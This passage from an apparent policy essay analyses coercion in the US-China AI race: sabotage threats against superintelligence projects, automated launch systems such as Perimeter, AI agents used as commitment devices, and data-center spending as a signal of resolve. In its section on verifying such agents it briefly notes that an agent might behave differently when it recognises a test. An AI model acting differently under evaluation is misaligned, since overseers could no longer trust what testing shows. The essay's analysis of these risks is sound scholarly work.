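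The risk a state would accept depends on what it expects to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even a much more capable AI could guarantee a disarming first strike, since the other side can hide or move its weapons and find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, a state that loses the race can still protect itself from conquest, so its threat to risk war over a data center is harder to believe.

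Delaney later estimated the odds for the case in which China threatens an American project. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three, but this treats the steps as largely independent, and the figures are one analyst's judgments.

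### Whether stopping is better than being stopped

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raises a more basic problem. A state that halts its AI program gives up roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

Suppose a builder gains 10 by finishing its project and loses 10 by giving it up, and that successful sabotage would do no harm beyond ending the project. If the chance of successful sabotage is *p*, carrying on is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 10 − 20*p*, on average. Stopping is worth −10, so carrying on is better unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If defiance instead risked a war worth −100, the builder should stop once the chance of war was above about 18%. The danger of war would then make the threat effective, but it would also make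 the threatener reluctant to carry it out.

Hendrycks and Khoja have two replies. First, they would tie the threat to especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, so that a builder could comply by changing its method. If that change lowered the builder's payoff by only 2, it should comply whenever the chance of successful sabotage was above 60%. Second, they point out that a defiant builder would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, even if no attack came. If protection lowered the payoff from defiance by 4, the threshold would fall to 40%.

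The weak point is the assumption that a state would lose only 2 by complying. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves consider a recursion the most plausible path to AI dominance, so a state that wants dominance would give up most of what it hoped to win if it complied, and the threshold would rise back toward 100%. Their reply works better for a state that wants advanced AI mainly for its economy, or races mainly because it fears losing.

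### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

A red line against fully autonomous AI research is a deterrent threat if nobody has started such research. If AI systems already do much of a rival's research, the same threat becomes compellence in practice, because the rival has to cut back existing work and show that it has done so, and the threatener has to set a deadline. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is strongest as a deterrent, but the gradual automation of research pushes it toward compellence.

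Compliance also has to make the builder safer. Suppose that carrying on brings a 50% chance of war. Using the same payoffs, stopping is better only if the builder puts the chance of being attacked anyway at less than about 39%. If it thinks an attack is equally likely either way, and less than certain, it should carry on. Reid Pauly called this problem the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). The steps a state takes to make its threat believable can also make its promise of restraint harder to believe. For example, a state that has secretly gained access to a rival's computer systems still has that access after the rival has stopped.

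A state building superintelligence would also want assurance that the state threatening it wouldn't use the pause to win the race. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead. But he expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. A red line that applies to both sides is therefore easier to accept than one that applies only to the rival, provided each side can check that the other is complying.

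Without such assurances, a red line could make a crisis more dangerous. Rehman and his coauthors warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for a moment of danger that neither can identify. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself for this instability, and argue that frightened states would be tempted to attack with or without MAIM. They are probably right about the temptation, but a leader who has publicly promised to act has one more reason to do so on doubtful evidence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the two governments formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would rely on making the American AI industry more resilient.

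### What governments have said, and what analysts have proposed

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly declared that it would sabotage or attack a rival's superintelligence project, and no other government is known to have done so. A private warning might not have become public. Mazarr, writing in 2026, saw little sign that either power was thinking along these lines. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead, and most reports on Chinese officials described a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them.

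The official steps on record fall short of a declared red line. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Trump has since created a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, as Wasinger and Yang (2026) explain in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*. Its recommendations could include a red line.

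The explicit threats have come from people outside government. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in TIME for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published a shorter version of their argument in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, in which they imagined how Washington might respond if Beijing took the lead and came close to building AI that could improve itself.

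The CNAS report drew attention for similar reasons. Wilkins (2026) covered it in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, referring to the report's author, Jacob Stokes. The report itself recommends an exercise to explore at what point, and how, Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Officials would have to answer those questions before they could draw a red line.

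## Handing the response to automatic systems and AI agents

A leader who has declared a red line can still decide, after a rival crosses it, that responding would be too harmful, and the rival knows this. The leader can get around this problem by giving the decision to a person or machine that doesn't have the same reasons for holding back. An officer might respond out of anger or a sense of duty, and a machine would respond because it had been instructed to.

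### From tripwires to the doomsday machine

The mildest version is a tripwire force, a small unit stationed where an attacker would have to fight it. Schelling wrote that the American garrison in West Berlin was too small to hold the city, but that its soldiers' deaths would make it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. A tripwire leaves the decision with the leader but raises the penalty for doing nothing, much as audience costs do.

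American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave others the authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz recount in *Out of the Loop* (2025). A commander under attack may worry less about mutual destruction than a president would, which makes the threat to launch more believable. Delegation also makes an unauthorized launch more likely. But a person still has to choose to fire, and could refuse.

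Kahn imagined removing that person. In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, he described a device deep underground that could destroy all human life, connected to a computer and to sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set the device off. Kahn thought this "doomsday machine" would be frightening and persuasive, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built such a machine but hasn't yet announced it when an American bomber attacks.

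### What Perimeter automated and what it left to people

The closest real equivalent is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union put into service in the 1980s. Once it was switched on, its radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Delegating Destruction*, 2026). If they detected one, the system checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

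Accounts differ on how much that official had to decide. Blair (1993) wrote that the general staff would activate the system by sending part of the codes that unlock the missiles, after which a small team had only to carry out mechanical procedures and the rest was automatic. But West Hawaii Today (2012), in an article about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, describes bunkers where a handful of duty officers might have had to decide whether to retaliate. If Blair is right, Perimeter was close to an automatic launch system, even though it had a crew, but if the officers had a real choice, it was delegated launch authority with an automatic trigger.

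Either way, Perimeter could not deter the Americans, because they didn't know about it. The journalist Nicholas Thompson told KPBS (2009) that nobody informed George Shultz, who was secretary of state when it came into service. When Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey answered, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Yarynich came to think keeping Perimeter secret was utter stupidity.

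The secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes an article in *Wired* in which Yarynich and another Soviet source say the system's purpose was to stop their own leaders from launching too early. A leader warned of an American attack might otherwise have felt forced to fire before the missiles landed. With retaliation guaranteed, that leader could wait to find out whether the warning was real.

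Perimeter is also weak evidence about coercion, because it automated a threat to retaliate, which was already fairly believable. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack has less reason to hold back. It is harder to make a believable threat to use nuclear weapons first against a rival that can retaliate with its own.

### Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments

There is no historical record of governments using automated launch systems to coerce a nuclear rival, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments in Britain. Their scenario takes place in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has a treaty obligation to help defend. Putin then makes one of three threats:

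- **Ambiguous:** Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit, under human control:** Putin says that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO does so.
- **Explicit and automated:** Putin makes the same nuclear threat, but an AI system would launch the weapon as soon as Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.

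Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public, who all read the ambiguous threat and then one of the explicit ones. After the ambiguous threat, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, 56% did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Respondents who read the automated threat put the probability of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled one. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line, at 20% compared with 10.9% of those who read the human-controlled threat.

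The wording of that study may have helped, because it stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, whereas a real system might include an override. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore dropped that sentence, and its counterpart in the human-controlled version, from a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024. In the third study, in October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read all three threats.

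| Effect of automation, compared with human control | First study (public) | Second study (public) | Third study (members of Parliament) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more probable if NATO crosses the line | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Less support for crossing the line | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| An accidental launch seems more probable | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

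The members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the ambiguous threat, 38.5% after the human-controlled one and 39.1% after the automated one. This doesn't fit well with the theory that automation makes a target back down by making the threat more believable, because the members were more willing to back down without finding the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer, and so chose the safer course. They may also have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for yielding to something unprecedented. Their greater willingness to back down could also be due to chance. The result has a p-value of about 0.02, and three independent comparisons would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 6% of the time.

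The threats also provoked a backlash. Compared with the ambiguous threat, explicit threats in the first study made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favor higher military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automated threats provoked no more backlash than human-controlled ones, perhaps because opinions were already close to the end of the scale. The backlash therefore seems to come from making an explicit nuclear threat, whether a human or a machine would carry it out. This might not deter a leader from making one during a crisis, because a rival's extra military spending takes years to matter.

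The findings come from a questionnaire about an imaginary crisis, answered by people who would not have to live with the result. The respondents were British and the threat was nuclear, so the findings may not carry over to Chinese or American officials facing a threat of sabotage. The scenario also avoided the hardest problem, proving that the system is on, by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz discuss this problem in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). Leaders dislike giving up control, so a rival may doubt that they have done so. A state is unlikely to share the source code, because it might reveal a weakness. And if automation brings an advantage, every state has a reason to pretend to have it. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects they found "meaningful but modest".

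### AI agents as commitment devices

An AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a task over many steps without supervision, could follow a more complicated rule than Perimeter's. For example, a government might instruct an agent to sabotage a rival's data centers only if several kinds of evidence pointed to fully autonomous AI research, to match its response to the size of the violation, and to stop when the rival did. Such an agent could counter salami tactics by responding to each small violation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents might carry out commitments with conditions too complex for an ordinary contract.

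The rival would have to be able to check that commitment, which means confirming that the agent's instructions are what the owner says, that the agent it examined is the one in use, that this agent controls the weapon, and that nobody can switch it off. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, reviews several ways of doing this. Early work in AI safety often assumed that AI systems could read each other's source code and so predict each other's behavior, but systems built like today's may be too opaque for that. Inspectors could instead run a copy of the agent through many simulated crises. However, the agent might behave differently if it recognized a test, and the rival could use the simulations to practice fooling it. Cryptographic methods might one day prove which model is running without revealing it, but they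 could not prove that nobody can switch it off.

The essay argues that threats and promises need different commitment devices. Someone who stands to gain from a promise will help to verify it, while the target of a threat has no reason to cooperate. A kidnapper can't use an enforceable contract to commit to killing the hostages. Threats are therefore better suited to crude mechanisms that outsiders can understand. This is a problem for the sabotage agent described above, because its flexibility makes it attractive but also hard for a rival to verify.

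An agent's intelligence may also weaken the commitment. Schwartz and Horowitz's theory assumes that a computer will launch even when launching is irrational, which is reasonable for a simple program. But an agent able to tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary data center might also understand that attacking the project could start a war. Rendall and colleagues grant that delegating to AI could make launch decisions more rational. That would be welcome in a crisis, but an agent that shared its owner's goals and reasoned well would back down whenever its owner would.

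The owner could give the agent different goals. Economists call this strategic delegation, and one of the essay's examples is a manager whose job is to keep a company in a market regardless of profit. A competitor that hopes to drive the company out then has to expect a fight. The tactic works only if the competitor can see the manager's goals and believes the owner won't change them.

Hammond and colleagues note that a threat of this kind is also credible only to the extent that people cannot intervene. A government that wants its rival to believe the threat therefore has a reason to take people out of the decision, since an override would return it to a leader who would rather back down. With the payoffs in the table for chicken, and a leader who would always use an override if there was one, the rival should yield if it thinks there is more than about an 18% chance that nobody can stop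 the system. The owner would therefore do best with a secret override that the rival thinks probably doesn't exist. But the rival can work this out, and will discount any claim about the override that it can't check. An automatic system that its owner can't prove is irrevocable deters no better than a convincing bluff, and is much more dangerous to own.

The same ability can serve both cooperation and extortion. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI system that commits to erasing private information after using it, which a person can't do. An AI inspector might examine a rival's data center, report only whether the rival had broken an agreed limit, and forget everything else. But ransomware victims, whose data is locked until they pay, have more reason to pay if they are sure of getting it back, so an agent that reliably released the data on payment would make the crime more profitable.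 MAIM would use the ability in both ways, since its threat of sabotage has to come with a promise to spare a builder that stops. If both powers deployed such agents, they could commit themselves to incompatible demands, which is the danger in a commitment race.

### How automatic threats go wrong

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on. A machine in his place would have followed its instructions. Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, would probably not have reacted, because it waited for nuclear explosions. Explosions are hard to misread, but waiting for them suits only a threat to retaliate. The system in their experiments has to react to missiles and aircraft on a radar screen. A system guarding a red line on AI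 research would have to react to intelligence estimates of what a rival was doing in its data centers, and those estimates are even easier to get wrong.

The Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and fed it mostly data that confirmed what officials already feared. According to *Out of the Loop*, the program's bias contributed to a war scare later in 1983, when Soviet forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise. Modern AI would not remove the problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that a system would have no data on fighting nuclear wars to learn from. There is also no data on stopping superintelligence projects.

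People who can override an automatic system may not do so. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Hammond and colleagues note that the operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it instead.

Hackers could disable an automatic system or set it off, and an adversary might be able to do the same by feeding it false data. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of war games by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, whose players included military officers and government officials. Many players with a way into the other side's nuclear command systems used it, and in one scenario 11% to 21% of the groups with such access launched a nuclear attack. A state that handed its deterrent to a computer might therefore tempt its rival to strike.

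False alarms also weaken the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage the target to back down, but this works only if backing down makes an accident less likely. Their respondents estimated the chance of a mistaken launch even if NATO respected the line, and a danger that exists either way gives NATO no reason to respect it. With the same payoffs as before, if the system had a 20% chance of starting a war even after the target complied, the risk needed to make the target yield would rise from about 18% to about 35%.

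### Pledges to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

By July 2026, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had said in some form that people would keep control of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. India and Pakistan had made similar statements. The association's list doesn't include the other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea.

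The United States, Britain and France made their pledge jointly in 2022. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Trump administration restated the American policy in May 2026. *Delegating Destruction*, published in January 2026, described Russia as having made no such pledge, but Russia's report to that year's review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty said that human judgment plays a decisive role. Trump and Xi have since reached an understanding on military AI more broadly, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026).

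These are statements of policy, and governments gave up little by making them. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the subject of the Biden-Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" because fully autonomous nuclear weapons were unlikely anyway. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have not formally renounced them. The United States is an exception, because Congress has passed a law stating that national policy is to require human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

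Governments also don't agree on what human control means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about the main terms, and Russia has opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. Perimeter might have counted as being under human control if an officer in the bunker really did make the final choice. A president could also keep the final decision while relying on AI for the warning that prompts it. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* describes keeping a human in the loop as necessary but "woefully insufficient".

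Schwartz and Horowitz want a legally binding ban on automated launch that each signatory also writes into its own law. They admit that other countries might find compliance impossible to verify, but think a formal promise would give states more to lose by cheating. The states most likely to want automated launch may refuse to sign. Rendall and colleagues expect it to appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and an AI race could put more states in that position.

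Most of the existing pledges also cover only nuclear weapons. They would not apply to an AI agent that launched a cyberattack in response to a rival's superintelligence project. A government might hand over that decision more readily than a nuclear launch, because a mistake would seem easier to survive.

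## Spending on AI data centers as a signal of resolve

A red line or an automatic response requires little sacrifice from a government until a rival tests it. A government can also try to show resolve by spending money in advance. Data centers are by far the most visible spending in the AI rivalry, but whether this spending should impress a rival depends on who pays and what the money buys.

### Fearon's two games

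*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares tying hands, where a leader loses something only by backing down, with sinking costs, where a leader loses something whatever happens. In both of its games, a defender and a challenger want the same thing, and neither knows how much the other values it. The defender chooses how large a signal to send, and the challenger then decides whether to challenge. If the challenger does, the defender either fights or backs down.

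An example from Slantchev shows how sinking costs can work. A government makes a demand on a rival. Winning is worth 10 to the government, backing down −10, and leaving things alone 0. If the rival resisted, a tough government would fight and a weak one would back down, but the rival can't tell which it is facing. Suppose escalating costs a tough government 5 and a weak one 11. The weak government would end up with −1 even if the rival gave in, so it never escalates. The rival can therefore infer that a government that escalates is tough, and it gives in. If escalating cost the weak government only 7, it would sometimes bluff, but the rival would still resist only 15% of the time, compared with 50% if escalation were free.

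In Fearon's model, leaders choose how much to spend, so a resolved leader spends just enough that no bluffer would want to match it. Slantchev's *Military Threats* explains that every resolved leader spends the same amount because the rival only needs to know whether the leader would fight. Spending more is wasteful, and spending less leaves the rival in doubt. This works only if some leaders value the prize highly enough to pay that much. Otherwise, some leaders still bluff.

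Tying hands can make a weak government willing to fight, but sinking costs can't, because the money is gone whether or not it fights. In Slantchev's example, a weak government gets −12 from fighting a weak rival and −15 from fighting a tough one, so it would rather back down and get −10. If a public promise lowers the payoff from backing down by 6, to −16, the government would rather fight either rival, so it is no longer bluffing. In Fearon's model, leaders can make the penalty for backing down as large as they like because they never incur it, since either the rival gives in or they fight.

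This is also why leaders do better on average by tying their hands. If the rival gives in, the government that made the promise gets the full 10, while the tough government that sank costs got only 5. But tying hands also raises the risk of war. A tough rival gets −1 from fighting the weak government and −10 from giving in, so it resists, and the promise then forces the government into a war it would otherwise have avoided. Fearon acknowledged that the logic ruling out bluffing in his model doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

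### Preparations that change the odds

Pure sunk costs are rare in international politics. *Military Threats* gives one possible example, the American nuclear missiles stationed in Western Europe during the Cold War, which were expensive but would not have changed the outcome of an all-out nuclear war. Most military preparations also improve the chance of winning. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, therefore argues that mobilizing an army both sinks costs, because the state has to pay for it whatever happens, and ties hands, because better odds make fighting more attractive compared with backing down.

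Bluffing then becomes possible again. In one of Slantchev's examples, a state holds territory that it values at 0.6, and a challenger may value the territory at anything from 0 to 1. The holder spends 0.07 on defense. A challenger that values the territory at more than 0.33 spends 0.33 on its own forces, and the holder gives up. About 13% of these challengers are bluffing and would have backed down if the holder had resisted. The holder gives up anyway because it can't tell which ones are bluffing, and the challenger's forces have reduced the holder's chance of winning a war. The holder could have kept bluffers out by spending about 0.28 at the start, but that would have cost more than it was worth.

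Like an army, computing capacity costs money and can improve a country's chance of winning. A rival in the AI race can cancel that improvement by building more capacity of its own, just as the challenger's forces undermined the holder's commitment to fight.

### How people judge costly threats

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. Installment costs are fixed payments that fall due later. Reducible costs are paid in advance, but the sender can recover at least part of them by carrying out the threat. A data center can involve all four mechanisms. Construction is a sunk cost, while power and staff are installment costs. The cost of the chips is partly reducible, because a country that goes on racing would have had to buy them anyway. Penalties for canceling contracts tie the builder's hands.

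Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z didn't withdraw from a disputed territory. The threat's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was "extremely costly". Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
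|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Sunk costs and penalties for backing down made the threat more believable only when they were high. A small payment may suggest that the sender isn't willing to make a large one. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both low and high levels. For installment costs, the difference in believability between a free threat and a very expensive one was not statistically significant.

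The ratings are harder to compare across mechanisms. All four experiments included the same costless threat, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of high sunk costs, so the wording of the scenarios seems to have strongly affected the ratings.

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports earlier experiments in which participants sent or received threats. Senders with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but receivers didn't give in as the senders expected. The signal cost only 2 on the same scale, so the result fits the later finding that small sunk costs don't impress people.

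*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Tying hands and sinking costs both affected how resolved the legislators thought the sender was, as they did for the public. But legislators varied a lot in how much they believed the signals, and the variation followed their general views on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. A huge data center might therefore convince some members of a rival government and not others.

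### What the spending does to critical risk

The table shows how four changes to the payoffs in the game of chicken would affect critical risk. A side should yield if the chance that its rival is stubborn is above this level. The amounts are illustrative.

| Effect of the spending | Press on alone | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Both press on | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 10 | 0 | −10 | −100 | 10% |
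| Costs 5 in every outcome | 5 | −5 | −15 | −105 | 10% |
| Makes the race more winnable | 15 | 0 | −10 | −100 | about 14% |
| Makes holding back costlier by 10 | 10 | −10 | −20 | −100 | 20% |
| Gives the rival a target worth 20 in a collision | 10 | 0 | −10 | −120 | about 8% |

If spending on data centers lowers the value of every outcome by the same amount, the differences between outcomes don't change, so the country's critical risk stays at 10%. Such spending can reveal resolve the country already has, but it can't create more. Added capacity does create resolve if it makes the race more winnable, because the country then has more to gain by pressing on.

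Suppose China doesn't know whether the American government values victory at 10 and defeat at −10, or victory at 50 and defeat at −50. The second government has a critical risk of 50%, so it is much harder to intimidate. It could reveal its type by spending 25 on data centers that earned nothing, because the first government would end up with −15 after that spending even if China yielded at once, which is worse than the −10 from losing the race. But if the data centers earned back 20 of the 25, the net cost would be only 5, and either government might be willing to pay it. Spending on data centers therefore reveals less about resolve when the data centers are more profitable.

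### Who pays, and whether it looks like resolve

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, the research firm TrendForce forecasts that these four companies, Oracle, and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu will together spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. If the two counts are comparable, the four Chinese companies together spend less than a third as much as the first four American ones. This comparison leaves out other Chinese companies and the Chinese state.

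In Fearon's games, whoever sends the signal also decides whether to fight. But companies pay for most U.S. data centers, while the president would decide whether to risk a conflict with China. A company's investment is evidence of what it expects to earn, and only weak evidence of what the president would risk. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies' motives may differ from their home government's, and that not all signals are intentional. If Washington guaranteed the companies' loans, taxpayers would share any losses, and the spending would be better evidence of the government's resolve.

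Plenty of evidence suggests that companies are spending on AI data centers for commercial reasons. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses, and Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also finds high demand for AI. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for 2026 by 5 billion dollars because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and it would be odd to interpret that cut as a sign of weaker American resolve.

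But some of the spending looks less like ordinary business. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that the five biggest technology companies now spend more on AI than their operations bring in. Alphabet's market value fell by almost $500 billion after its latest results, but the company still plans to invest up to $205 billion this year, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). A Chinese official could see this as determination. But a company that expected enormous profits later would behave the same way, so the spending alone can't show whether it reflects determination.

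Spending on AI data centers would be a stronger signal of resolve if a country kept building after it stopped making commercial sense, because then only resolve or stubbornness could explain it. But if a stock market crash forced American companies to cut back, China might conclude that the United States was no longer willing to race, when only its investors had changed their minds.

### Whether debt makes slowing down costlier

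Spending can also bind a country without anyone intending it to. Technology companies increasingly finance their AI infrastructure with debt, share sales and data-center deals, InternetUA reports. They have also signed contracts for years ahead. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than 3 trillion dollars to future leases, construction, energy and equipment, according to *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Alphabet's share is over 1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier.

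These contracts don't automatically make it harder to slow down. If a company owes rent on a data center whether or not it slows down, the rent lowers its payoff by the same amount in every outcome, so critical risk doesn't change. But a slowdown could take away the revenue the company needs to pay the rent. The company might then default, which would also hurt its lenders and builders. The government would suffer too, from lower growth, falling share prices and angry voters.

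A cost of this kind ties the government's hands, because the government can avoid it by pressing on. In the table, raising the cost of holding back by 10 doubles the critical risk to 20%. People also tend to continue a project because of what they have already spent on it. If leaders did that with AI, even pure sunk costs could make them less willing to stop.

The cost of a slowdown depends on what the country has to give up. Data centers have many uses besides building superintelligence, so if the United States agreed only to stop training more capable models, companies could still run existing ones for paying customers. They would lose some future growth, which would upset investors who had paid for it, but they could keep most of their current revenue. Shutting the data centers down would be far more expensive. Debt is therefore a stronger reason to resist a broad moratorium than a narrow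 limit on the most dangerous research.

Debt could also bind Washington without Beijing noticing. Beijing might see only companies trying to make money and expect them to stop when ordered. The debt would then make Washington more likely to press on without making Beijing more likely to yield.

### Data centers as hostages

A rival can also threaten to destroy large data centers, as it would under MAIM. The more a country has invested in such sites, the more it stands to lose in a conflict and the more reason it has to yield, whereas a signal of resolve is supposed to show that it won't.

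With the payoffs in the table, the effect is fairly weak. Having data centers worth 20 to lose in a collision lowers critical risk only from 10% to about 8%, because a collision is already so bad that losing them makes little difference. If the data centers also raised the gain from winning by 5, they would have to add 45 to the loss from a collision to bring critical risk back down to 10%.

Data centers matter more as hostages if the rival can attack them without starting a war. It could disable one site and threaten to disable another, and that threat would be more credible than a threat of war. But data centers this vulnerable would do less to make the race winnable for the side that built them. Spreading the same capacity over many sites would help, since the rival would have to attack more of them to stop the project, and a larger campaign would be harder to hide.

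American companies have invested more in AI data centers than large Chinese companies have, so China probably has more targets than the United States does. The data centers' owners would have good reason to ask Washington for better protection, but in a crisis they might also urge it to back down.

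## Why it can pay to seem irrational

Even if a government spends heavily on data centers, its rival may still doubt that it would accept a collision, since no sensible government would. The government might therefore try to convince its rival that it isn't entirely sensible.

Discussions of this idea often confuse three cases. In a game of chicken, a drunk driver really is irrational. A sober driver who pretends to be drunk only seems irrational. A sober driver who throws out the steering wheel makes a rational decision to give up the ability to act on reason later. Any of them might make the other driver swerve. If the other driver doesn't, the pretender can still swerve and lose only the contest, but the driver without a steering wheel will crash. The drunk driver may crash even if the other driver swerves.

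### Ellsberg's lectures and the idea of useful madness

In a lecture on blackmail in Boston in March 1959, Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg added that some threateners, such as Hitler, really are irrational.

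Ellsberg's later lecture, *The Political Uses of Madness*, was about appearing mad. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) reports that he described two ways for a blackmailer to be "convincingly mad". One is to be unpredictable, so that the victim thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything". The other is to be perfectly rational in pursuing abnormal goals, for example by not minding a war or by refusing anything short of total victory. A leader who said he would not mind an AI catastrophe would be claiming to have such goals.

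Unpredictability works best on a victim who will tolerate only a tiny risk. In the table for chicken, the rival should yield only if the chance of a collision is above about 18%, so a 1% chance of madness would not move it. It would yield to a 1% chance only if its loss from a collision were about 2,000 instead of 100. A leader with abnormal goals can also sway a rival that tolerates larger risks, because a rival that believes in those goals can be nearly certain that he will carry out the threat.

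Ellsberg's main example was Hitler. The Harvard Crimson reported that he said the decision to abandon Czechoslovakia depended on Hitler's determination to carry out his threats. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice to American leaders.

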